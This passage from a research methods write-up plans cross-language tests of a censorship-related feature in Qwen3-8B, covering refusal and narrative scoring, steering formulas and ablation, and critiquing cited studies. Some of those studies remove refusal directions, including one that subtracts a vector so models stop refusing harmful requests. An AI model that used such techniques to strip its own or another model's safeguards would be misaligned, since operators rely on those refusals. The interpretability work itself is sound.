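- **Official narrative.** This is a rating from 1 to 5, given only to answers with some content. The report on it should include the number of answers rated, because an intervention that removes refusals also changes which questions enter the average.
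- **Factual accuracy.** The scorer checks each answer against a list of facts that the experimenter wrote beforehand. For example, Pan and Xu required an answer about Gao Yu to say that she is a journalist who was arrested.

Simple automatic scoring can detect refusals. Pan and Xu searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "I am unable" in answers shorter than 100 characters, and the results agreed with human and AI assessments more than 90% of the time. But the phrases and the length limit need adjusting for each language, and the method would miss most deflections.

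### What Frank found in English and Chinese

Frank's English set has 32 prompts, covering eight topics in four wordings each, from neutral to provocative. The Chinese set has 16 prompts, with only the two most provocative wordings of each topic. The fair comparison is therefore with the 16 most provocative English prompts, so the table gives refusals as counts and adds how many of the English refusals could have been to those 16.

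| Model | English refusals (of 32) | Possible refusals on the 16 harshest English prompts | Chinese refusals (of 16) | Average narrative score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 0 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
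| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

For GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini, Frank gives 18.8% in one place, which is 3 of 16, and 4 of 16 in another.

The mismatch in wording can't explain the results for the first four models, because they refused none of the 32 English prompts, including the 16 harshest. The differences are small, though. If language had no effect and three questions changed between refusal and answer by chance, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the four models together, but they answered the same questions, so they are not four independent tests.

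GLM-Z1 is the clearest case because the content of its answers changed as well. It refused questions in Chinese about censorship and Hong Kong as well as Tiananmen, and its other Chinese answers leaned noticeably towards the official narrative. GLM-4, from the same company, also refused some questions in Chinese but stayed nearly neutral on the others. This suggests the company's later training can change how a model behaves in Chinese, although the two models may differ in other ways.

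The matched comparison is inconclusive for Qwen3-8B, which refused four prompts in each language. If all four English refusals were on the harshest wordings, the matched rates would be 25% in both languages, with no gap. If none were, the gap would be 25 points. Frank observes that Chinese models tend to refuse a topic however gently the question is worded. If Qwen3-8B refused all four wordings of a single topic, two of those would be among the harshest, and the matched English rate would be 12.5%.

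The score of 4.83 also doesn't show that Qwen3-8B is more deferential in Chinese, because Frank published no average narrative scores for English, and the English score could be almost as high. Anyone who tests the feature will have to measure the English score before intervening, since the starting scores determine how far the score in each language can move.

Other figures for the same model show how much a baseline depends on how it is measured. Qwen3-8B refused 23.6% of one set of 72 prompts. In a wider survey of models, it censored questions about China 74 percentage points more often than the Western parallels. Differences in the prompts, the service that ran the model or the definition of censorship could explain the spread. The baseline therefore has to use the same prompts, scoring rules and copy of the model as the interventions.

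### From refusal to official narrative

The three Qwen generations show why refusals alone are a poor measure of censorship. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1 of 16 prompts, Qwen3-8B refused 4, and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none, so counting only refusals would make Qwen3.5 look the least censored. But the narrative scores rose with each generation, from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5.

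Frank rightly treats this as a suggestive trend, because it covers four models from one company. Qwen3.5-9B's zero is not entirely clear either, because two of its answers were short scripted statements that the AI judge also marked as similar to refusals. But *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* found the same shift in four generations of Qwen models that accept images, with far more trials. Those models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture, so the cause of the shift is uncertain.

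Qwen3-8B both refuses and gives narrative answers, which makes it a useful but awkward subject. An intervention may affect these two behaviours differently, and their mix may vary between languages.

### How a small set of questions can mislead

Frank's wider survey compared how often 46 models censored questions about China and the matched questions about other countries. A first round used 8 prompts and seemed to find large differences in many models. With 32 prompts, most of them disappeared:

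| Model | Difference with 8 prompts | Difference with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

A positive number means more censorship of questions about China. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 ended up within 10 points of zero. With 8 prompts, a single changed answer moves a rate by 12.5 points, which can't easily account for swings of 60 points or more. The first 8 prompts were probably also unrepresentative of the larger set.

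This lesson applies to Frank's language comparison, where one changed answer among the 16 Chinese prompts moves the rate by more than 6 points. It also applies to the Qwen3-8B feature. Thirty questions can be enough to detect a large, consistent effect of steering, but a modest difference between two languages could easily depend on which thirty the experimenter chose.

The human coding of Chinese answers in Frank's study has a related weakness. The study reports 32 answers for each of four models, but these seem to come from only 16 prompts, each answered once without any intervention and once with a control direction removed. The differences between models are large enough to hold up despite this, since the coders found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and in none of GLM-4's.

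### Whether the judge is reliable in both languages

Frank also checked the AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, against a human on 96 answers from models under ablation. Gemini marked 43 of them as evasive in the Communist Party's favour, and the human agreed on 14. The human considered most of the other 29 partly factual, generic or accurate. The human marked only about 15 answers as evasive in total, so Gemini missed almost none but raised many false alarms.

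The narrative scores in the table above come from the same Gemini model, so some may be too high. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exact scores, particularly because human coders also found heavy propaganda in the Chinese answers of Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B and none in GLM-4's.

Using the same judge before and after an intervention cancels out the judge's bias only if the bias is the same for both sets of answers. Gemini's false alarms were concentrated on incomplete answers, which a partly successful ablation might produce. The judge could then miss a real improvement, and might do so more often in one language than in the other.

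Human coders who read each test language should therefore score a random sample of answers from every language and condition, without knowing whether the model was under an intervention. Human coders can disagree too. Frank's two coders had complete agreement on refusals in Chinese and good agreement on propaganda, but only fair agreement on evasion.

Translating all the answers into one language before scoring would let the judge read them all in the same language. Pan and Xu did this with GPT-4o, translating English answers into Chinese, and human reviewers found no errors in a 5% sample. But translation can soften or strengthen a political phrase, so it is worth scoring some answers both before and after translation.

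A second AI judge also helps show how much a result depends on the judge. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, both judges found that Chinese models used official framing more than other models did, but the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 depending on the judge. A finding that models differ may therefore be reliable even when the estimate of how much they differ is not.

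### What larger studies suggest about language

Pan and Xu found that every model they compared refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the differences between languages were smaller than the differences between Chinese models and the others. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the others refused less than 3%. This gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain it.

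In several question pairs, the English wording is more critical than the Chinese, which complicates the language result. If critical wording provokes refusals, the true effect of Chinese may be larger than the measured effect. But a phrase such as "June Fourth incident" may itself trigger a refusal because Chinese censors have targeted it for so long.

Chinese prompts also affect models built outside China. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused some of Frank's questions only in Chinese. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, prompting in Chinese shifted answers towards official framing about as much in non-Chinese models as in Chinese ones. A likely cause is that both groups learn from Chinese text that reflects official views and censorship.

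Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is worth including in the baseline as a comparison. If its answers shift towards the official line in Chinese as much as Qwen3-8B's do, a feature exclusive to Qwen is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift. The feature would more plausibly explain any additional shift in Qwen3-8B.

Traditional Chinese would be a useful extra test condition. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* compared answers in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, with answers in Traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. It used a classifier with 91% accuracy at telling censored from uncensored text, and found censorship bias in every model tested. If Qwen3-8B's answers also differ between the two scripts, the trigger for deference would be narrower than Chinese in general.

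All these studies only measure answers. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* also changed models' politics in one language and checked the others. It trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, on English statements from party manifestos, with either the left-wing or the right-wing response marked as preferred. It then asked them to agree or disagree with 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

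The models' opinions moved in the intended direction in all five languages, by similar amounts on most issues. The main exception was the Llama model trained towards the right, which showed significant differences between languages on the welfare state. If the models held separate opinions in each language, we would expect only their English answers to change, so the result favours opinions shared across languages.

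Of these studies, this one is the closest to the test of the Qwen3-8B feature because it intervenes in one language and measures the effect in others. Its results make some transfer between languages more plausible, but training can change much more of a model than adjusting a single direction does. The five languages are also culturally close and well represented in training data, and the study warns that Chinese might behave differently. Most of its questions allowed only agreement or disagreement, so they would not detect a model that refuses in one language and recites an official narrative in another.

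## Steering the feature in each language

Once the baseline shows how far the scores in each language can move, the experimenter adds the feature's direction while the model answers and compares how much the scores change in each language. The calculation leaves several choices open, and some of them can make a feature that works in both languages seem to work only in English.

### The steering formula

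Jiralerspong and Bricken change the activation at each token like this:

x′ = x + α · sₘₐₓ · d

- x is the model's activation at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B.
- d is the feature's decoder direction, a list of the same length.
- sₘₐₓ is the highest value the feature reached on the dictionary's training text.
- α is the steering strength, which the experimenter chooses.
- x′ is the changed activation, which the later layers receive in place of x.

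For a three-dimensional example, let x = (2, −1, 0.5), d = (0.6, 0, −0.8) and sₘₐₓ = 15. At α = 0.5, the formula adds 7.5d = (4.5, 0, −6) to x, so x′ = (6.5, −1, −5.5). At α = −0.5, it subtracts the same vector, so x′ = (−2.5, −1, 6.5).

We measure how far an activation extends along d by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. The total is 0.8 for the original activation. Positive steering raises it to 8.3, and negative steering lowers it to −6.7.

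A maximum of 15 is realistic, since Jiralerspong and Bricken give it as typical for their features. They also rescaled the activations before training the dictionary, so that a typical activation has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) of 64. If d has a length of 1, as in the example, a strength of 1 adds a vector about a quarter as long as a typical activation. A strength of 4, the highest they used for this feature, adds one nearly as long as the activation. The experimenter should check the real length of d and convert the steering vector back to the model's own scale before adding it.

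### Layer and tokens

The dictionary covers one layer in the middle of the network, so that is the natural place to add d, but the best layer may depend on the language. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) added vectors at one layer at a time. In Llama 2, languages with less training data benefited most from changes in the early and middle layers, while languages with plenty of data were more sensitive to changes in the upper layers.

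If steering has no effect in Chinese, the reason could be just that the chosen layer suits English better. Adding the same direction, d, a few layers earlier and later in every language would test this with little extra compute. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so d may keep its meaning in those layers, but this isn't guaranteed.

Another problem with steering at every token is that the same question can have more tokens in one language than in another. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, counted the tokens in a list of mostly everyday words. Mixtral averaged 1.3 tokens per English word and 3.5 per Mandarin word, while Gemma 2 averaged 1.2 and 1.4. With a tokenizer like Mixtral's, steering would be applied at many more tokens in a Chinese question than in its English translation. Qwen3-8B's tokenizer probably handles Chinese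 much better, but the experimenter should still report the token counts. Repeating the test with steering only during the answer would show whether steering the prompt tokens affects the result.

It seems safest not to steer the first token in any language. Qwen3-8B produces some activations up to ten times the usual length, especially at that position, and Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded such outliers when they trained the dictionary.

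### One maximum or one for each language

The value of sₘₐₓ comes from training text that was very likely mostly English. Suppose the feature reaches 15 on that text but never exceeds 5 on Chinese text. These figures are invented, but they show how the same addition can be ordinary in one language and extreme in the other:

| Amount added (α · sₘₐₓ) | Share of the English maximum | Share of the Chinese maximum |
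|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 100% |
| 7.5 | 50% | 150% |
| 15 | 100% | 300% |

Steering too strongly in Chinese could mislead in two ways. The Chinese answers might break down at a strength that leaves English answers intact, which would hide a real effect. Or they might become more official only because the addition is unnaturally large, which is Che and Li's objection to ordinary steering.

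Measuring a separate maximum for each language doesn't fully solve this. If the feature is almost inactive in Chinese, its Chinese maximum is close to zero, so steering at a strength of 1 adds almost nothing. A null result would then come from the calibration. A maximum also depends on a single token and tends to rise with the amount of text, so each language needs a similar amount of comparable text. A high percentile, such as the 99.9th, would be more stable.

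The published strengths could instead be too high in English. The feature responds to Chinese politics, so its highest activation may have come from one of the few Chinese samples in the training text.

The simplest solution is to add the same amounts of the feature in every language, plot the scores against the amount added, and mark each language's natural maximum. Readers can then compare languages both at equal amounts and at equal shares of their maximums.

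The steering strengths should include positive and negative values, some of them small. Some published answers changed at a strength of 0.5, the smallest step tested, so the effect may begin at a lower strength. Jiralerspong and Bricken had the model choose the most likely token every time. Weak steering can change the probability of an official answer without changing which token is most likely, so sampling several answers per question would detect weaker effects.

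Picking the steering strength that works best in each language would make a weak effect in one language look as good as a strong effect in another. Schut and colleagues chose their strengths on five words that they kept out of the main test. A few political questions kept out of the main test could serve the same purpose here.

### What to record besides the score

Steering may make answers incoherent at lower strengths in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steering led to invalid answers more often in other languages than in English. Each score should appear with the number of unusable answers, and comparisons between languages should use strengths at which answers in both remain coherent.

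A model that stops refusing may still give false answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they weakened the feature, the model attempted the requested passages but usually made them up. Steering a model to answer questions about June 4th in Chinese could likewise produce invented details.

Steering can change which language a model answers in, even when an instruction specifies one. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards each of 32 languages. In one example, the model answered a Russian prompt in Russian despite an instruction to respond in English, but adding a direction for English produced an English answer. Steering towards a language can also affect the content of answers. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), adding language directions improved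 models' accuracy on tasks they had to learn from examples in the prompt.

The political direction d may also partly encode the language of the text. To check, the experimenter can subtract the average English activations from the average Chinese ones and compute the cosine similarity between the result and d. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For two random lists of 4,096 numbers, the similarity is usually within 0.03 of zero.

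However, real directions in a model can be similar without representing the same thing. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for a single software tool that a model can call were similar across languages, but so were the directions for different tools. The similarity for d therefore needs comparing with the similarities for unrelated features.

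The experimenter should also test every steering amount with several control directions, scaled so that the added vectors have the same length. Random directions may affect the model too little, because they probably miss most of the patterns that the later layers use. Directions from real but unrelated features, such as the Qwen-only feature for leap years, are a stricter control. The Falun Gong feature is stricter still, because it concerns a sensitive Chinese topic.

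The effect to compare between languages is the average score with the political feature added minus the average score with the same amount of a control added. If the political feature raises the Chinese score by 0.4 and the controls raise it by 0.3, little of the increase is specific to the feature.

### Why positive steering alone is weak evidence

Strong enough steering can insert a feature's content into almost any answer. When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Llama with the floating-islands feature and asked what was on its mind, it replied, "I am a floating island resort". The reply is not evidence that Llama normally has this belief. Turning up the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

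The political feature could work the same way. Steering it could make answers in Chinese, French and Swahili more official even if the model's ordinary answers in those languages don't depend on it.

Harmless questions help to detect steering that mostly inserts content. Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote 30 for the copyright feature, including one about watering houseplants, and translations of these would suit the political test. The steering is mostly inserting content if party slogans appear in advice about houseplants at the same strength that changes the answers about Taiwan.

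Negative steering is more informative because subtracting the direction doesn't supply the facts about June 1989, so a frank and accurate answer has to draw on knowledge elsewhere in the model. Negative steering can still lower the score for the wrong reasons, by damaging the answer or moving it off the subject of China.

The most convincing result would be that steering the feature gradually changes the model's political answers in both directions in every language, at strengths within the feature's natural range. This change would also be larger than the one the controls produce, and it would not appear in answers about houseplants.

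### English directions in other languages

The directions in the experiments below came from comparing activations on contrasting texts or from training a vector for a purpose. None came from model diffing, so the experiments are evidence about steering across languages in general.

Schut and colleagues tested four models on 72 words, such as "animal" and "bus". Each word had ten open-ended prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word and language, they computed a direction from sentences containing the word and contrasting sentences without it. They added this direction while the model continued a prompt. A trial succeeded if the word appeared and the text did not collapse into repetition.

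Directions from English text generally worked best, even when the prompt was in another language. The proposed explanation is that the models choose content words in a representation close to English and translate them in later layers. When the models wrote Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers for between 41% (Aya 23, the most multilingual model) and 71% (Gemma 2) of the words.

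This is encouraging for a feature found in English, but the experiment differs from the political test in important ways. It counts steering as successful if it inserts a word, which is the weak kind of evidence that positive steering provides. Schut and colleagues also added a second direction to keep the output in the intended language, and reported results for the best layers.

Qwen may not favour English in the same way either. Mahmoud and colleagues found that Qwen1.5, an earlier Alibaba model, tended to convert prompts into Chinese internally. If Qwen3-8B does this too, a direction found in English may lack the advantage that English directions had in the other models. It could also lie close to the Chinese representation and work better in Chinese than in English.

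*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* found that directions from other languages raised the average rate of the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%, but in Chinese they generally did worse than directions computed from Chinese text.

For comparison, the experimenter could also compute a direction from official and plain answers written in Chinese and steer the Chinese prompts with it. If this direction changes the answers and the feature found in English doesn't, the failure is specific to that feature.

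In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, English directions also changed which tool a model chose when the request was in Chinese, Japanese, French or Spanish. But the tool definitions stayed in English, which may have made the transfer easier, and a Chinese question about Tiananmen would contain no such English text.

Transfer may weaken as languages become less alike. For each language, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a vector that moves activations on prompts in that language towards those on equivalent English prompts, then tried some of the vectors on other languages. Transfer worked better between languages with more similar representations. But they tested only six pairings, such as Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese, and chose them for their similarity, so the result is weak evidence about a pair as different as English and Chinese.

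Mahmoud and colleagues also added the vectors to English maths questions, to see whether a change that helps one language harms another. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 32.0% to 31.6% with the Spanish vector and to 24.8% with the Japanese one. They attribute the larger losses to greater distance from English, but their results fit this explanation only loosely, since the French vector lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and the Bengali one by only 1.2.

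The political test should include several languages between these extremes, such as French, German and Japanese. If the effect weakens from French to Japanese to Chinese, distance between representations is a plausible cause. If it remains strong in Japanese and disappears only in Chinese, something particular to Chinese is more likely.

The closest political precedent is *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, in which directions derived from English texts also shifted the models' ideology in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This result makes it plausible that political directions transfer across languages without adjustment, but the experiment did not include Chinese and changed far more than one feature.

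### Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering

Nadeem and colleagues cover far more languages in *Bias Beyond Borders*. They steered Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat to make their answers to the Political Compass Test more neutral. Their method, Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, has four steps:

1. Collect the model's activations on political statements in each language.
2. For each language, find a rotation that lines its activations up with the English ones. A rotation changes the direction of a vector but not its length.
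3. Subtract the "biased" activations from the "neutral" ones in this shared space, and average over the languages to get a single steering vector.
4. Apply the vector while the model answers, with a strength of γₘₐₓ(1 − u). Here γₘₐₓ is the maximum strength, and u runs from 0 to 1 as the model becomes less certain of the next token. Confident answers therefore receive more steering.

As printed, the last formula subtracts a vector that points towards neutrality, which would make the answers more biased. One of the signs is presumably a misprint, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check the signs first.

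The scores run from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean left-wing or libertarian answers, and positive scores mean right-wing or authoritarian ones. Each average covers 62 statements:

| Language | Before steering | After steering | Share of the leaning that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 | 33% |
| Chinese | −0.55 | −0.18 | 33% |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 | 31% |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 | 34% |

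Results were similar in the other languages. In all 32, between 31% and 44% of the original leaning remained. Portuguese answers moved to the right and Zulu answers moved to the left. This suggests that the vector makes answers more moderate, whichever side they start on, which is different from raising or lowering agreement with one government. It seems less likely that the vector represents a position on a left–right axis, because adding it should then have moved answers in every language the same way.

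The Chinese result is also weak by itself, because the 95% confidence interval before steering ran from −1.55 to 0.44, so the answers had no clear leaning to remove. Nadeem and colleagues report no control that steers along a random direction, so general disturbance might account for some of the moderation in any of the languages.

The rotation matters most for this question. If deference lies along (1, 0) in a model's English activations and along (0, 1) in its Chinese ones, adding (1, 0) to a Chinese activation leaves its second number unchanged, so the English direction has no effect on deference in Chinese. Rotating the Chinese activations by a quarter turn lines up the two directions, so the same vector works for both languages.

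A rotation can line up any direction with any other, so successful steering after a rotation does not show whether the languages share one direction or each have their own. Nadeem and colleagues would have had to apply the English vector to the other languages without a rotation to find out. Instead, they compared their method with one that computes a separate vector for each language. The separate vectors worked less evenly, particularly in Asian languages with little training data.

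A rotation could still be useful as a second condition in the test of the Qwen3-8B feature, after the unaltered direction. Fitting the rotation on translated nonpolitical text would keep it from being tailored to the political answers. If steering then worked in Chinese only with the rotation, Qwen3-8B would probably have a Chinese counterpart of the feature in a different direction.

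## Ablating the feature in each language

Steering can't show whether the model uses the feature when it answers on its own, so the next step is ablation. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no ablations of the Qwen3-8B feature. The closest evidence comes from Frank, who ablated a different political direction in the same model. Those results need careful reading because, at the strengths Frank lists, the ablation formula reverses the direction instead of removing it.

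### Three ways to remove a feature

The narrowest operation subtracts only what the feature itself adds to the activation:

x′ = x − f(x) · d

Here x is the activation, d is the decoder direction, and f(x) is the encoder's value for the feature, which is 0 where the feature is inactive. The experimenter subtracts from the model's real activation rather than the dictionary's reconstruction, because the reconstruction is incomplete.

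The encoder for a Qwen-only feature takes only Qwen3-8B's activations as input, so there is no need to run Llama. But BatchTopK, the rule that decides which features count as active, compares activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the feature could count as active on a Chinese token in one batch but not on the same token in another. Using one fixed threshold for every language is safer.

Projection removes everything along the direction, whichever features put it there:

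x′ = x − (x · u) u

Here u is d rescaled to length 1, and x · u is how far x extends in the direction of u.

Average replacement sets the component to a typical value, m, instead of zero:

x′ = x − (x · u − m) u

The same idea works for the feature's own value. The experimenter then subtracts (f(x) − f̄) · d, where f̄ is the feature's average.

The invented example below shows how the component changes at two tokens, assuming d has length 1. At the first token, the feature is active and contributes 3 of the total 5. At the second, it is inactive and other features contribute 2.

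| Operation | Component where the feature is active | Component where it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Subtract the feature's contribution | 2 | 2 |
| Project out the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Replace with an average of 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Negative steering by 4 | 1 | −2 |

Only negative steering pushes the second token below zero, although the feature was inactive there.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied this kind of steering in three models, including Qwen3-8B. To stop the models from refusing harmful requests, they subtracted the same vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. The effect barely depended on the attention scores, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. Freezing the scores at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83%.

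This suggests that subtracting the same amount from every token has nearly the same effect on later layers wherever the model attends. Ablation removes more from some tokens than from others, so its effect can depend on which tokens the model attends to, and those may differ between an English question and its Chinese translation.

Negative steering can lower the scores even in a language where the feature is never active, whereas subtracting the feature's own contribution cannot. A drop in Chinese under negative steering therefore doesn't show that the Chinese answers rely on the feature.

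### A reference value for each language

Projection sets the component to zero, but zero may be an ordinary value in one language and an abnormal one in another. For example, the direction may partly encode the language of the text, which would give all Chinese text a high component. These figures are invented:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Average component on ordinary questions | 0.5 | 6 |
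| Average component on political questions | 4 | 9.5 |
| Change when projection sets it to 0 | −4 | −9.5 |
| Change when the language's own average replaces it | −3.5 | −3.5 |

Political questions raise the component by 3.5 in both languages. In English, projection removes little besides this increase, but in Chinese it also removes a baseline of 6 present on every question. If the Chinese answers then changed more, the feature would seem to matter more in Chinese, when the cause might be that projection removed more. Replacing the component with each language's own average instead removes 3.5 in both.

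Some evidence suggests that the levels differ between Chinese and English in Qwen3-8B. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) compared 16 pairs of Chinese and English prompts with the same political content. Activation was about 0.3 higher for the Chinese prompts at the layer where Frank locates the start of routing. This supports measuring a reference value in each language. However, all the prompts were political, so the gap could be a constant offset for Chinese or a stronger response to political content. Measuring activation on nonpolitical questions in both languages would distinguish these two explanations.

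Zero is usually a safer reference value for the feature itself, because most features are inactive on most tokens. A feature that is active on most Chinese text would be an exception, which the experimenter can check by counting the tokens where it is active.

The baseline's matched questions about other countries would be suitable text for computing the average, because they are political without being about China. Averaging over questions about Tiananmen or articles from state media would leave part of the deference in place.

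If Qwen3-8B defers more in Chinese because the component is high on all Chinese text, setting the component to its Chinese average would preserve the cause of the deference. Setting it to the English average on Chinese prompts would test this. It seems best to report the results with zero, with each language's own average and with the English average, since a conclusion that depends on the reference value is not very secure.

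### What strength means in Frank's formula

The political direction in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* did not come from model diffing. Frank computed it by subtracting a model's average activation on 24 control prompts from its average on 24 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics. The ablation formula was

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where h is the activation, v is the direction with a length of 1, and α is the strength. The component after the intervention is (1 − α) times the original. At α = 1 this is ordinary projection, but any α above 1 leaves a component with the opposite sign, and any α above 2 also makes it larger than before:

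| α | A component of 3 becomes | A component of −2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 5 | −12 | 8 |
| 8 | −21 | 14 |
| 12 | −33 | 22 |
| 20 | −57 | 38 |

Frank tested the last five strengths on Qwen3-8B but never tested 1, so all of these interventions reversed the direction. Unlike negative steering, which moves every token the same way, they push tokens with a negative component towards the political side.

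The strength behind each published result is as follows:

- **The main sweep on Qwen3-8B** used 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20. Most refusals persisted at 2, none remained at 8, and the answers became less coherent at 20.
- **The wrong facts in Qwen3-8B** come from answers across this sweep, with all strengths pooled.
- **The three-model panel and the negative controls** have no stated strength.
- **A later check on Qwen3-8B** used 2, 5 or 8, depending on the layer.

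So no published result is identifiable as a clean removal at α = 1.

The later check was meant to fix a flaw in the main sweep, which used some of the same prompts to choose the strength and to evaluate it. Frank chose the strength on two prompts, then evaluated it on two others about Tiananmen and eight from a broader set. But the unaltered model already answered all ten, so the check could not show whether ablation removes refusals. With the ablation, the model refused one of the eight at two of the six layers, which shows that ablation rarely adds refusals.

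### How much the answers changed in three models

Frank reports that ablating the political direction removed censorship and produced accurate answers in GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. This finding is based on human coders' classifications of answers to English prompts. The safety direction in the last column comes from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones.

| Type of answer | No intervention (32) | Political direction ablated (32) | Safety direction ablated (32) |
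|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the party's favour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Ablating the political direction led to two fewer evasive answers and two more accurate ones. If two answers changed by chance, they would both change in the same direction half the time. Nearly half the answers were already accurate before ablation, so there was little censorship to remove.

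The small improvement doesn't seem specific to the political direction either. The number of accurate or partly factual answers rose from 20 to 24 when Frank ablated the political direction, and to 25 when Frank ablated the safety direction. These figures combine the three models, so we can't tell whether each one improved.

The panel is weak evidence that removing the direction makes the models state facts they had withheld. The unaltered models' accurate answers do show that they know many of the facts, and Frank's stronger conclusion, that the models have the facts and only a learned policy stops them from stating them, may still be right.

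### The negative controls

To check that any disturbance wouldn't have the same effect, Frank ablated directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction, at six layers in each of five models. The table gives the largest change in the number of refusals that any of these produced:

| Model | Refusals with no intervention | Largest change from a control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 72 | 2 |
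| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 48 | 3 |
| GLM-4 | 5 of 48 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 48 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2 of 48 | 2 |

These controls are reassuring only for Qwen3-8B, where refusals were common enough for a difference to show. In Phi-4-mini, the sentiment direction raised refusals from 3 to 7, an increase of four that Frank describes as a change in a single prompt. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the largest change from a control equals the total number of refusals. If that change was a decrease, the control removed every refusal, as the political direction is supposed to do.

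Frank says the political direction eliminated refusals entirely in Qwen3-8B, but that direction was specific to Tiananmen. A direction computed from eight topics lowered refusals on the 72-prompt set only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, or by about four prompts. This is not much larger than the two-prompt change from a control.

Another problem is that projecting out a random direction removes very little. After Jiralerspong and Bricken's rescaling, an activation typically has a length of 64. Because it has 4,096 numbers, its component along a random direction is usually around 1 in size. The political component could easily be several times larger, in which case the random control would disturb the model far less at the same α.

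A fairer control would move the activation at each token as far as the political ablation does. If the ablation subtracts a feature's own contribution, the control features also have to be active on the test questions, because subtracting an inactive feature does nothing. The leap-year feature is therefore useless as a control here, although it is a reasonable one for steering. The experimenter would need to choose controls separately for each language, since a feature that is active on an English question may be inactive on its translation.

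### Wrong facts in Qwen3-8B

Ablation had a very different effect in Qwen3-8B. The model stopped refusing, but it described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party. The table converts Frank's percentages into numbers of answers. Ten answers fall outside its categories.

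| Type of answer | Political direction ablated (96) | Safety direction ablated (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 37 | 0 |
| Wrong date | 19 | 3 |
| Generic text that loses the topic | 13 | 1 |
| Garbled | 18 | 7 |
| Refusal | 0 | 17 |
| Evasion | 1 | 11 |
| Partly factual | 0 | 6 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0 |

Frank writes that 72% of the answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date. Those two categories make up 39% and 20% of the answers, and together they cover 56 of the 96, or 58%. We get 72% only by adding the 13 generic answers, for a total of 69. A rate of 58% is still very high, and only one of the 96 answers was accurate.

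Frank's explanation is that the direction in Qwen3-8B carries both knowledge about the topic and the signal to censor it, so ablating it removes both. This is plausible because the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts includes everything that distinguishes the sets, and prompts about Tiananmen differ from the controls in topic as well as sensitivity.

The comparison with the safety direction supports this explanation less than it seems to. When Frank ablated the safety direction, 28 of the 48 answers were refusals or evasions, so at most 20 could have named a wrong event.

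The strength of the intervention could also be the cause. At α = 8, a component of 3 becomes −21, which the model may never produce on its own. The later layers could process such an activation incorrectly even if the direction carried no factual knowledge.

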